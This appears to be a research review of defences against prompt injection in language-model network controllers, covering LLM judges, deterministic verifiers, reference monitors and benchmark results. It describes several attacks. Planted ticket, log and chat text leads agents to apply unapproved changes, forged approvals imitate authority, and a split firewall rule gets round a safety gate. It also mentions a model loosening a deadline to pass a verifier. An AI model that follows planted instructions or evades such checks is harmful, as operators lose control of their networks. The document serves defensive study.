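On AgentLure, a benchmark in which the right action depends on outside material, attacks succeeded in 33.1% of 320 runs without a defence and in 5.94% with SIEVE, which completed 97.5% of ordinary tasks. IPIGuard, which holds the agent to a plan made in advance, let through 2.81% of attacks but completed only 42.5% of ordinary tasks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, SIEVE reduced successful attacks from 11.99% to 0.34%. Running the code first cut calls to the judge by 43% compared with judging every monitored action, with no loss in completed tasks. A language model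 answered SIEVE's confirmation requests in place of the user, so the study didn't test how tired or hurried people would answer.

In SIEVE, the judge can approve an action that the code has found to contradict the graph. Liang and colleagues allow this because a legitimate task can change as new information arrives. In a network controller, this would be risky if the contradiction concerned a missing approval or a router outside the maintenance window. A designer can avoid the risk by letting the judge overrule a forecast of the likely steps but not a failed authorisation check.

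### Errors that the model and the judge share

Two checks offer much less protection than their separate error rates suggest if they tend to fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined language models that grade other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same wrong answer. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. SIEVE's judge uses the same underlying model as the agent by default, which makes shared errors more likely. Bimo and colleagues paired a Qwen model with a Llama-based one, which should help, but they did not measure how often the two made the same mistake.

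Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the overlap between judges. Across ten of them, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 would mean identical ones. Ten such judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same answer:

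effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With n = 10 and r = 0.21, the effective number of judges is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more judges at that correlation cannot raise it above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8.

The same correlation also matters with only one translator and one judge. Suppose each errs on 5% of instructions. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of instructions. With a correlation of 0.21, both would fail on about 1.25%, five times as many. These figures are only illustrative, because Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation between judges, and nobody has published the figure for a network translator and its evaluator.

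A second judge of a different type may still make the same errors as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, on marking work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at a high effort setting. Possible causes suggested in the paper include shared training and criteria that every judge reads too literally, but its data could not separate them.

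Agreement between judges is still some evidence that a verdict is correct. AgentTrust stores past verdicts to guide later ones. When Yang stored only verdicts on which two judges agreed, the share of stored verdicts that were correct rose from 70% to 97%, but the judges agreed on only 62% of the cases. In a controller, the remaining cases would need a person or another check.

### How well a judge matches human labels

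An operator needs to compare a judge's verdicts with human labels before relying on it, and high agreement can mislead when most cases are harmless. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) compared a small open model's verdicts on 54 outputs with Reynolds's own labels. On whether an output had completed its task, the judge agreed with the labels 66.7% of the time, the same score as always giving the most common answer. On safety risk it agreed 72.2% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 79.6%. The judge identified none of the 11 outputs that Reynolds had labelled as risky, even though its prompt described the correct behaviour for each item.

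The judge had also graded 18 of its own outputs, so Reynolds repeated the test with two judges from outside the tested group. Of the seven outputs that broke a policy, the better judge found six when its prompt included the correct behaviour and three when it didn't. A network evaluator would normally have to work without that information, since nobody can supply the right answer for each new instruction.

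The study is too small to establish a general failure rate. It used 18 test items, which one person wrote and labelled, and only small open models as judges. The stronger judges in AgentTrust did far better when scored against labels that a second person had checked. But a controller built on a small local model may be closer to Reynolds's case than to Yang's.

Reynolds also cites a benchmark by Alloula and colleagues in which judges received altered definitions of what was safe. The judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, but applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15%. This matters for networks because local policy often departs from common sense. If a company forbids a connection for contractual reasons, a judge may still approve it because it looks harmless.

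A judge can be misled if an attacker can influence the fields it reads. SIEVE's attack success rate rose from 5.94% to 7.5% when the attacker knew its scoring policy. Liang and colleagues examined the 19 attacks that succeeded in the main test and found that the judge had no authenticated version of the task to compare with the one it received. They conclude that such cases need evidence from a trusted source outside the conversation.

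## The view that a deterministic verifier should decide what is applied

A language model's refusal and an evaluator's verdict both depend on how a model reads text, and an attacker can rewrite the text. A deterministic verifier takes the final decision away from models. If every proposed change must pass the verifier before it reaches a device, an attacker who fully deceives the language model obtains only a harmful proposal, which the verifier can still reject. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing authorisation rules for AI agents, with the aim that the software should block a call that breaks the rules even when the agent proposes it deliberately.

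Persistence also helps the attacker less, because 200 wordings that lead to the same proposal all get the same verdict. The attacker has to find a different proposal that passes, and a narrow intermediate representation leaves few to choose from. Li's satellite system has ten types of hard constraint, such as switching off a satellite or setting a deadline. A deceived model cannot disable encryption or create an administrator account through this format, because the format cannot express either action.

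An operator can also change the model without rewriting the verifier. When Li replaced a 9-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one, the share of intents translated fully correctly fell from 87.6% to 54.2%. But only 59.6% of the smaller model's translations passed the verifier's structural checks, so most of its errors led to a refusal rather than a wrong change.

### The reference monitor

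The principle is much older than language models. In the early 1970s the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on the problem. The panel worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access, because a barrier around the computer does not stop someone already inside. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user may do.

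Anderson set three requirements for this checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can edit it can switch it off. The system must always invoke it, and any program that may bypass it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody has grounds to believe it works in every case.

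A commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system, met none of the three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call GCOS III to read or write data, and most of GCOS III ran with the confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III could itself be treated as the checking mechanism, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and attackers in several test exercises had broken its protection.

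A language model falls far short of the third requirement because nobody can examine billions of parameters and establish how the model will respond to every input. The panel also saw little value in evidence from attempted attacks, the kind that developers now publish about refusals. Every known team hired to break into a computer system had succeeded, and Anderson argued that even a failed attempt would not show that a system was secure, because the team might have missed a flaw.

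*Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the three requirements to language-model agents. Its monitor, ARM, is a proxy that every call from the model to a tool must pass through. ARM runs in a separate process, so the agent cannot alter its rules. Testers can examine each of its four layers of rules separately, and any one of them can block a call. This protection depends on the proxy being the only route to the tools, and in a network controller, a forgotten script with its own router password would be a second route.

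*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a similar separation on an agent that manages files. Its external monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. In 1,350 trials, the agent removed no file outside the scope of its permission. It still deleted files within that scope in 31 of 42 trials that exploited a legitimate permission. The paper presents the perfect scores as evidence that the code is correct, not as an estimate of robustness, because the checks are deterministic by construction.

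### Eight passes from format to route

Li's verifier examines each proposal in eight passes and stops early if it finds a fatal error.

| Pass | What it checks | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Schema | The required fields are present and the priority level is valid | A proposal without a priority |
| 2. Entity grounding | Every satellite, orbital plane, region and traffic class exists | Satellite 454 in a network of 400 |
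| 3. Type safety | Each constraint applies to the right kind of object | A deadline attached to a satellite instead of to traffic |
| 4. Value ranges | The numbers are within their permitted limits | A latitude of 120 degrees |
| 5. Conflicts | The constraints do not contradict one another | Switching off a satellite and routing through it |
| 6. Physical admissibility | Deadlines are no shorter than the minimum for a single hop, set at 2 milliseconds | A deadline of 1 millisecond |
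| 7. Reachability | The remaining satellites are still connected | An exclusion that splits the network |
| 8. Feasibility | Each flow has a route that meets all the hard constraints | A deadline that no route can meet |

Some findings lead to a warning but do not block a change. The sixth pass warns when a latitude limit would remove more than half of the links. The seventh warns when a proposal would switch off at least half of the satellites, and gives a stronger warning at three quarters. Li treats these thresholds as rough indicators.

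### Accept, reject or abstain

The eighth pass returns one of three verdicts. ACCEPT means it has found a suitable route for every flow in the proposal, and it returns those routes as a witness. REJECT means no such route exists. ABSTAIN means the verifier has no algorithm for that combination of constraints.

Li divides the combinations that the verifier can decide into five groups, called fragments, and uses a standard algorithm for each:

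- **F1, exclusions only.** Breadth-first search spreads out from the source one link at a time until it reaches the destination or has nowhere left to go.
- **F2, exclusions and a deadline.** Dijkstra's algorithm finds the route with the lowest total delay, and the verifier compares that total with the deadline.
- **F3, exclusions and a hop limit.** Breadth-first search stops once it has used the permitted number of links.
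- **F4, a deadline and a hop limit together.** The quickest route may have too many hops, and the route with the fewest hops may be too slow. A version of Dijkstra's algorithm therefore records the lowest delay to each satellite separately for each number of hops.
- **F5, several routes that share no link.** The Edmonds–Karp algorithm treats each link as a pipe that can carry one unit. The number of units that can flow from source to destination equals the number of separate routes.

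Capacity reservations fall outside the fragments, as do requests that combine separate routes with a deadline or hop limit. The verifier also abstains on a proposal that names no traffic, such as an order to switch off an orbital plane, because there is no flow to route. Abstention was the most common verdict in Li's benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of software that interprets meaning in network control loops, lists a certified low-orbit routing compiler with the same restriction. Its table also includes a system in which a language model diagnoses the errors, so a reported validation step is not necessarily deterministic.

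After an abstention, the system sends the proposal to a conventional router rather than stopping the change. The router uses Dijkstra's algorithm but has no certificate that a suitable route exists. By default, it should refuse to compute paths if it cannot meet the hard constraints. Another setting relaxes soft constraints but never hard ones. Li has not yet evaluated these fallbacks under changing network conditions. For a stricter gate, an operator could hold every abstained proposal for a person to review, but this would delay much ordinary work.

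### A 30-millisecond demand from São Paulo to New York

Suppose an operator asks for traffic from São Paulo to reach New York within 30 milliseconds, and the model translates the request faithfully. The proposal would clear the first seven passes. It has all its fields, both regions exist, and the deadline applies to a flow. The deadline is positive, nothing contradicts it, and it is well above the 2-millisecond floor. The proposal switches off no satellites, so the network stays connected.

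The eighth pass runs Dijkstra's algorithm from São Paulo. The algorithm always extends the quickest unfinished route, so it settles satellites in order of their delay from São Paulo. Because every link adds delay, a route that exceeds 30 milliseconds can't come back under the limit. If the algorithm settles every satellite within 30 milliseconds without reaching New York, no route can meet the limit, and the verdict is REJECT.

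The search proves the request impossible because it compares paths by delay. The figure Li gives, about 63 milliseconds, would not prove this on its own, because it is the delay on the path with the fewest hops, and a path with more hops might be faster.

If the model responds to the verifier's error message by raising the deadline to 70 milliseconds, the new proposal may pass and give the operator a change they did not request. For future work, Li suggests showing the operator the final constraints in plain language and asking for confirmation before applying them.

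### What the theorem guarantees

Li's soundness theorem covers only the ACCEPT verdict. If the verifier accepts a proposal and returns a witness, some routing assignment satisfies all of the proposal's hard constraints on the network that remains after the exclusions.

The proof takes the five fragments in turn. In each one, the software removes the excluded satellites and links from the map before the algorithm searches it, so any route the algorithm finds avoids them. Dijkstra's algorithm computes the delay, the layers of the search give the number of hops, and Edmonds–Karp finds routes that share no links. The witness is an example of what the theorem claims to exist, so someone who distrusts the search can confirm the result by adding up the route's delays and counting its hops. The verifier abstains on unsupported combinations, so they cannot produce a false acceptance.

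The theorem does not establish that traffic will follow the witness, because a separate router computes the tables. A router that always chose the quickest path could break a hop limit even when a slower path with fewer hops was available. Li tested the whole system in four simulated scenarios (a satellite failure, maintenance of an orbital plane, avoidance of polar links and a combination of constraints) and found no violations with either of two routers, which is reassuring but does not prove that none can occur.

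The certificate can also go out of date, because it applies to the map that the algorithm searched and the satellites keep moving. Li expects operators to issue intents minutes or hours before they take effect, so a careful system would repeat the check when it applies the change.

The guarantee also covers only the constraints stated in the proposal, so the verifier can certify a route for a mistranslated instruction. In the benchmark, about 11% of feasible intents produced proposals that passed the structural checks but differed from the reference answer. The eighth pass stopped some of these because the model had set a bound too tight to meet, but it could not detect a wrong number that the network could satisfy. The theorem does not rule out harm from a correctly translated instruction either.

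### Results on 240 synthetic intents

Li tested the system on 240 synthetic intents with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model run on a local computer. Of the intents, 80 had a single constraint, 100 had two to four, 30 depended on an event, and 30 were labelled infeasible. The verifier found 17 more that no route could satisfy, which brought the infeasible total to 47. It accepted none of the 47, although it abstained on some instead of rejecting them.

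In a separate test, Li introduced eight types of structural error 30 times each, and the verifier detected all 240. Since Li designed at least one verifier pass to cover each type, this mainly tests whether the code works as intended. The verifier also detected all 15 targeted attacks, which tried to exhaust the network's resources, combine contradictory constraints or exploit boundary values. However, heavy loss of capacity leads only to a warning in Li's design, so the verifier may not have blocked the attack that switched off 19 of the 20 orbital planes.

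The checks took a median of 0.72 milliseconds and at most 1.9 milliseconds, while the language model took an average of 15.7 seconds to translate. Speed is therefore no reason to leave the verifier out of a system like this one.

Accuracy might look like a reason. When Li removed the verifier, the share of proposals that fully matched the reference answer rose from 86.2% to 91.7%. Li calls the higher figure misleading, because without a verifier nothing filters out the proposals that ought to fail. The published percentages imply these counts:

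| Configuration | Passed the structural checks | Matched the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 240 (no filtering) | 220 |
| Verifier without retries | 223 | 203 |
| Verifier with retries | 235 | 207 |

The benchmark has a reference answer for every intent, including those the network cannot satisfy, so a model can score a match by faithfully translating an impossible request. Turning on the verifier without retries removed 17 proposals and 17 matches, which suggests the removed proposals were mostly of this kind. With retries, 12 more proposals passed the verifier, but only four more matched the reference. The model may have got the other eight through by changing what the operator had asked for. These were separate runs with random link delays, so chance could explain part of the difference.

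Before Li added the eighth pass, 72% of infeasible intents passed the verifier unchecked. The other passes were just as deterministic, but none of them searched for a route that met all the constraints together. A deterministic verifier therefore protects a network only against the dangers its rules cover.

### Checks that can only refute

An ACCEPT from Li's verifier comes with a route as proof, but many checks can only show that a proposal is wrong. Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, call these intrinsic checks and define them by a one-way implication:

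output is correct ⇒ output passes the check

An output that fails the verifier's checks must be wrong, but one that passes may be wrong too. Masood and Nofal measured how often outputs that passed were wrong when small language models did three kinds of network task.

| Task | What the check requires | Lines of code | Accepted outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding contradictory requirements | No verdict of "no conflict" when the text both allows and forbids the same connection | 43 | 0% |
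| Translating requests into rules | Every location and address block appears in the request, and the number of rules roughly matches the number of requirements | 49 | 5.6% |
| Turning log lines into templates | The template can regenerate the original line | 28 | 14.4% to 30.0% |

These programs are short enough for one person to read in full, so they meet Anderson's third requirement. The results also depend heavily on the task. Contradictory statements leave evidence in the text, but an over-general log template can regenerate the original line and still be wrong.

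The translation check could also help against planted text, although Masood and Nofal did not test it for this. If a line in a log led the model to open access to a server that the operator never mentioned, the output would fail the check because the server's address is not in the request. A check like Li's second pass would accept the address as long as it existed on the network.

Their complete system, Touchstone, sends a request to GPT-5.5 when confidence in the small models' answer is too low, and returns that model's response as final, so it is not a reference monitor. This suits its purpose of keeping most sensitive data inside the company while maintaining accuracy, but a controller that copied the arrangement would apply some changes without checking them.

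A verifier can also correct a proposal instead of refusing it. *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents* (2026) describes an application for mobile networks that never applies the model's output directly. Its validator checks the format, discards operations that are not on an approved list, and forces numbers into fixed ranges. For example, it keeps the limit on how long data may wait in a queue between 5 and 100 milliseconds. It would reduce a hostile request for 5,000 to 100, which limits the damage but still gives the attacker the worst permitted value. If the configuration as a whole is invalid, the validator restores a default. An attacker might also exploit this by sending an invalid request to wipe out a carefully tuned configuration.

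### Batfish and the verification of whole configurations

Most networks run on device configurations rather than Li's purpose-built format, and engineers can draw on two decades of research into checking those configurations. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) divides this research into two kinds. Data-plane verification checks a property of how a network forwards traffic, such as whether guests can reach the payroll server. Control-plane verification starts from the configuration and checks whether the forwarding behaviour it produces will have that property.

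Batfish is an open-source tool for this work. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) describes its design, which is meant to derive the forwarding behaviour a configuration would produce before anyone applies it. If a property fails, the tool produces a packet that violates it. For the payroll server, it might produce a packet from a guest laptop that would get through, with enough detail for an engineer to trace the fault.

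The original version of Batfish was too slow for large networks. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, report a thousandfold improvement in performance, which allows detailed analysis of networks with thousands of nodes within minutes. That is fast enough for a scheduled change, but not for a mobile network's sub-second control loops, where designers have to settle for quicker and narrower checks.

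Batfish analyses the configuration itself, so its results don't depend on whether an engineer or a language model wrote it. Its value as a defence depends on which properties the operator checks and whether a failed check stops the change.

### A firewall interface with one blocking gate

*Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (Taghiyev and Aslanbayli, 2025) describes a prototype that uses Batfish but does not let it block changes. An administrator types a request such as "allow HR laptops to reach the payroll service in office hours". One language-model agent matches the names to known addresses and services, a second writes the rule in an intermediate representation, and ordinary software carries out the remaining steps.

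Two linters, programs that look for common mistakes, examine the rule first. One checks for general faults such as empty address lists and invalid port numbers, and the other for problems specific to Palo Alto firewalls. Both only warn the administrator. The Safety Gate then blocks any rule that allows traffic from any source to any destination, leaves out the source or destination zone, or specifies no protocol. If the rule passes, a compiler turns it into Palo Alto commands. Batfish then checks those commands for syntax errors and for references to objects that do not exist, and the prototype displays the results.

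By Anderson's standard, only the Safety Gate belongs to the security mechanism, because the administrator can ignore everything else. The gate stops one dangerous kind of rule, but an attacker might get round it by splitting that rule into two, each covering half of all source addresses. Together, the two rules open the firewall as widely as the forbidden one, but a gate that looks only for "any" as the source would miss them. Batfish could catch them with a reachability query, which computes the combined effect of the rules, but Taghiyev and Aslanbayli have left such queries for future work.

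The prototype passed about 85% of its tests. Each test paired a handwritten request with the expected intermediate representation and firewall commands, and the output had to match exactly. The figure therefore measures translation accuracy and gives no estimate of how many hostile requests the gate would stop. All the tests used synthetic networks, and the prototype does not send configurations to real devices.

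### Verifying rules before the kernel enforces them

Samdaliri and Yao (2025), in *PACE*, designed a verifier for a firewall that responds to attacks automatically. Software on a computer watches for suspicious connections and describes them to a language model, which proposes a firewall rule. If the rule passes verification, a program in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would enforce it immediately. The design uses eBPF, a technology for running small, restricted programs in the kernel.

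An attacker can influence the model here by sending traffic, even though no operator types an instruction. For example, an attacker might make the company's own database server look suspicious so that the model proposes to block it. The first stage of verification, called the semantic bound, would reject this proposal after checking it against a list of essential services and trusted addresses. It also rejects rules with wildcards, which could cover far more traffic than intended.

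The second stage checks five invariants, which are properties that must hold after every change. The rule must not block any essential service or conflict with other rules. The same traffic must always get the same decision, chains of dependent rules must end within a fixed depth, and a previously verified configuration must be available for rollback.

Samdaliri and Yao generated 1,000 rules with ChatGPT-5, and 963 passed both stages without a retry. Their results table implies that 23 of the 37 rejected rules failed the semantic bound and 14 failed because of chain depth, although they attribute most of the rejections to chains of rules that were too deep. They describe no hostile prompts in this test, so the pass rate mainly measures how well the model followed its instructions. The prototype has no kernel enforcement, which they leave for later work.

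The paper includes a theorem about combining policies, which is meant to let the system add verified rules without rechecking the whole set. The theorem assumes that conflicts between rules are transitive: if rule A conflicts with B, and B with C, then A conflicts with C. Conflicts between ordinary firewall rules are not transitive. Suppose one policy has a rule that allows a connection, and another has a rule that blocks it at the same priority. Each policy is consistent alone, but together they conflict. If conflicts were transitive, the first rule would also conflict with itself, since it conflicts with the second and the second conflicts with it. The theorem therefore does not cover this case, which matters most, and a controller should check the combined rules after every addition.

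### What the verifier has to trust

Samdaliri and Yao assume that their verifier contains no errors and acknowledge that a mistake in the invariants would undermine the whole system. They suggest building a future version with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs about software. Such a proof could show that the code follows its rules, but someone would still have to choose the right rules.

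The verifier also depends on its data. *Agenra* gives the example of a monitor that looks up an address in a directory. If an attacker has compromised the directory, the monitor can follow its rule correctly and still approve the wrong address. Similarly, a routing verifier may certify a route that no longer exists if its map shows a failed link as working. The operator therefore has to protect the map, the list of essential services and the approval records as carefully as the verifier's code.

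A missing rule is harder to notice than a corrupted record because every check appears to work while the verifier accepts anything the rule would have forbidden.

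## How the three defences compare on the same attacks

Most of the studies described so far tested one defence on their own attacks, so nobody can rank the defences by their published rates. *NetInjectBench*, a July 2026 preprint, tested all three kinds of defence on the same set of attacks on network operations.

Each of its 130 scenarios gives a language model a task from an operator, such as finding the cause of packet loss, together with a piece of operational text such as a ticket note, a firewall log or a chat message. The model chooses one action from six mock tools. Three of the tools read telemetry, logs and runbooks, and a fourth opens an incident ticket. The other two can do harm. One queries the network's topology, which may expose sensitive details, and the other applies a configuration change.

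The text is harmless in 40 scenarios. Another 40 are weak attacks, in which the text contains a blunt instruction to ignore policy or apply a change at once. The 40 strong attacks imitate authority, for example with a forged approval from a manager or a runbook update that purportedly overrides change control. The last ten scenarios contain a genuine approved change, so a defence cannot score well by refusing everything.

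In every scenario, the operator is honest and the attack is in the ticket, log or message. The results therefore apply directly to a controller misled by what it reads, and only indirectly to one whose operator is hostile. A check that looks only at the proposed change and the approval record would treat a proposal the same way whether it came from a hostile operator or a misled controller. Marking a log as untrusted would not stop a harmful request from the operator.

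### Seven settings and 240 attack cases

The researchers ran the 80 attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, small open models that an operator could host locally. That gave 240 cases for each of seven settings, although two outputs under the safety prompt were unusable.

| Setting | What it adds | Unsafe actions, weak attacks | Unsafe actions, strong attacks | Unsafe actions, all attacks |
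|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Safety prompt | A warning that the text is untrusted and that changes need verified approval | 13.4% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| Reminder | The safety prompt, plus a short repeat after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
| Delimiting | Markers around the text, with an instruction to treat it only as evidence | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| Second-pass judge | A second call to the same model, which assesses the proposed action | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
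| Blanket block | Code that refuses every configuration change | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Metadata gate | Code that compares each change with the approval record | 0% | 0% | 0% (0 of 240) |

The judge receives the operator's task, the proposed action and general rules about risky tools, but not the planted text or the approval record. The gate allows a configuration change only if the trusted record shows an approval, an open maintenance window, a change request number, and the same tool, device and patch as the proposal. When the judge or the gate refuses a proposal, the system carries out a safe action instead, such as fetching logs.

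In the four settings that depend on a model's resistance or judgement, strong attacks succeeded about three times as often as weak ones. Attack strength made no difference to the blanket block or the gate, neither of which reads the text. The blanket block's 12 failures were all topology queries, which its rule didn't cover. The safety prompt stopped only one of those 12.

The averages combine very different results for each model. With the judge in place, the unsafe-action rate was 28.75% for Qwen, 1.25% for Mistral and zero for Llama, so Qwen accounted for 23 of the 24 unsafe actions. The judge did better than the blanket block for Llama and Mistral. Qwen also had the highest unsafe-action rate without a defence, at 96.25%. Each model served as its own judge, so the experiment can't show whether a different judge would have protected Qwen better.

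On the approved changes, the blanket block refused all 30 cases (ten scenarios on three models), while the gate and the safety prompt allowed all 30. The researchers did not test the judge on these cases. It might have refused many of them too, because it never sees an approval and the system rejects any proposal the judge marks as unverified.

### How much of the safety came from the judge

The table seems to credit the judge with cutting unsafe actions from 82.5% to 10.0%, but its own block rate rules that out. The judge blocked 15% of proposals, or 36 of 240, and 24 unsafe actions still went through. Even if all 36 blocked proposals were unsafe, the number of unsafe proposals that reached the judge was at most:

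36 blocked + 24 missed = 60, or 25% of cases

Without a defence, the models produced 198 unsafe actions. With the defence, at most 60 unsafe proposals reached the judge, which caught at most 36 of them (60%). The drop of at least 138 before the judge assessed anything makes up at least 79% of the total reduction.

The most likely explanation is that the first pass, in which the model chooses its action, used a protective prompt, though the paper never specifies which one. The undefended prompt is very unlikely, because the models ran at temperature zero and should have made nearly the same 198 unsafe proposals again. The safety prompt fits well. It left 61 unsafe actions when used alone, so the judge would have caught about three in five and blocked almost nothing safe. The reminder and the delimiters, which left 52 and 44 unsafe actions, are also consistent with the totals. With the reminder,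 the judge would have caught 54% of the unsafe proposals and mistakenly blocked eight safe ones. With the delimiters, it would have caught 45% and mistakenly blocked 16.

The gate had no such help. It blocked 82.5% of proposals, exactly the undefended models' unsafe rate, and the paper says both the gate and the blanket block processed decisions a model had already made. The blanket block's results are consistent with this, as it stopped 186 configuration changes and allowed the 12 topology queries.

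The 10.0% measures a judge working after a prompt had already removed most of the attacks, while the zero measures the gate alone. If the judge had reviewed all 198 unsafe proposals and rejected 60% of them, about 79 would have gone through, a third of all cases. This is only an illustration, because the proposals the prompt suppresses may also be the easiest for the judge to reject.

The gate's score of 99.17% for usefulness under attack follows from the same arithmetic. The undefended models chose a useful action in 40 of the 240 cases. The gate blocked 198 proposals and replaced each with a safe action, bringing the total to 238. It didn't make the models harder to mislead, and a misled model could still give the operator a false explanation of the fault, which the benchmark doesn't score.

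### Why the gate scored zero

The gate refuses any change without a matching approval, and none of the attack scenarios has one. Its result of zero configuration changes therefore follows from this rule, provided the code works. The paper states this and presents the result as enforcement, assuming attackers cannot alter the approval records. The 95% upper bound for the sample is 1.58%.

Testing the code is still worthwhile. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, 473 attacks on the monitor exposed one implementation flaw, since fixed. The *NetInjectBench* gate refused all 90 test calls in which some detail of the approval was wrong or missing.

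The gate's handling of topology queries is harder to assess. The paper lists every condition for a configuration change but mentions only "sensitive-read constraints" for topology queries. The ten approved scenarios all concern configuration changes, so a rule that refused every topology query would have done just as well on them.

The comparison with the judge is also uneven because the researchers withheld the approval record from it to test whether removing the planted text was enough. A judge that received the record might have matched the gate on these attacks. The experiment gives good evidence that a model cannot supply authorisation facts missing from its input, but much weaker evidence that code is better than a model at judging whether an action is harmful.

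### A similar test in which the detector came first

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a broader set of tasks and ranks the defences in a different order. It tests two models on 13 tasks with 12 tools, including tools that change configurations and set values on industrial equipment. The attacks were again placed in material that the model read. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, which had caused the most difficulty for *NetInjectBench*'s judge. Each figure is the share of 156 attacks that achieved the attacker's goal.

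| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Safety prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Safety prompt and marked text | 42% | 40% |
| Marked text and a detector | 10% | 0% |
| Code: list of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Code: thorough checks on each action's details | 9% | 22% |
| Code: permissions limited to the current task | 1% | 8% |
| Task-limited permissions, marked text and detector | 0% | 0% |

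With the larger model, the detector and marked text stopped every attack, while the strictest code let 12 through. All 12 came from one task, in which planted text led the model to write a false statement in a report it had permission to write. *NetInjectBench* has no attacks of this kind, because its unsafe actions are all unapproved changes or sensitive queries. The gate's first place on that benchmark therefore depends partly on which attacks are included.

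The detector was the same model as the agent, prompted to act as a classifier. With the detector on, the 7B model never proposed the attacker's action, so the detector must have worked on the incoming text before the model proposed an action. *NetInjectBench*'s judge assessed the proposal without seeing that text. The two results are compatible if Qwen can detect planted instructions in the text but cannot determine from a proposed change whether anyone approved it.

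The detector's perfect score is seriously limited because the attacks were fixed in advance. Aljumaily and colleagues estimated the effect of ten attempts by combining the rates for individual tasks. By that estimate, the safety prompt would fail on 85% of the 7B model's tasks, and the prompt with marked text on 60%. The detector's estimated failure rate stayed at zero, but nobody had tried to design an attack against it. Aljumaily and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

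At the opposite extreme, a simulation in the same study assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model. Under that assumption, every defence that relied only on the model or a detector necessarily failed completely. Task-limited permissions still let through 23% of attacks, but none involved a severe action such as changing a setpoint.

Results also varied widely among the programs. The list of permitted tools stopped few attacks on the 7B model because an attacker could use a permitted tool with a harmful destination or value. In a separate count of 33 working attack variants, the list would have let through 27, simple checks on such details 18, thorough checks 6, and task-limited permissions 1.

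The choice of defence affected how many ordinary tasks the 1.5B model completed. It completed half without a defence and 37% with the detector. With task-limited permissions it completed 71%, because the code blocked unauthorised actions that the model had started by mistake. The 7B model completed nearly all of its ordinary tasks in every setting.

### Larger models and longer attacks

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) compared their system, ToolFence, with 11 other defences on general AI agents, using larger models. ToolFence uses a language model to turn the user's request into a set of permissions, and code checks every action against them. If a legitimate step seems to lack a permission, another language model decides whether to grant it.

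On one benchmark, with Llama 3.3-70B as the agent, 45.4% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 42.3% succeeded with marked text. A language model that judged every action against the user's request cut the rate to 7.0%, close to ToolFence's 5.1%. This judge made 2.8 calls per task and took 3.6 times as long as the undefended agent, whereas ToolFence made 0.9 calls and took 1.8 times as long. When Li and colleagues removed the code that checks where sensitive values come from, ToolFence's rate rose to 24.0%.

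The gap between defences depended on the attack. On AgentDojo, with Qwen3-max as the agent, a detector called PromptArmor let through 0.8% of attacks and ToolFence let through none. On a benchmark that spreads each attack over many steps and records, PromptArmor let through 60.3% and ToolFence 29.4%. *NetInjectBench* tests only the first action a model takes, so it cannot measure this difference. The ToolFence figures come from its developers, which is a reason for caution about its margin over the alternatives.

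### What newer models change

The Gray Swan results that The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 5 show that an undefended rate of 82.5% no longer describes the best models. If a controller used a model as resistant as Opus 5, and the results carried over to tickets and logs, a gate would have few unsafe proposals left to stop. A rerun of *NetInjectBench* on a frontier model would settle this, but nobody appears to have published one.

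Tests outside the laboratories have produced higher attack success rates. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, gave the OpenClaw agent a real virtual machine with working email, chat and web access, then attacked it in 169 ways. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average of 19.6% across 19 models, with 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These models are older or smaller than the current flagships.

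Chat messages deserve particular attention because many network teams coordinate repairs in channels that their assistant can read. The group-chat attacks in *LivePI* succeeded with all five models, and chat messages were also a weak point for the safety prompt in *NetInjectBench*.

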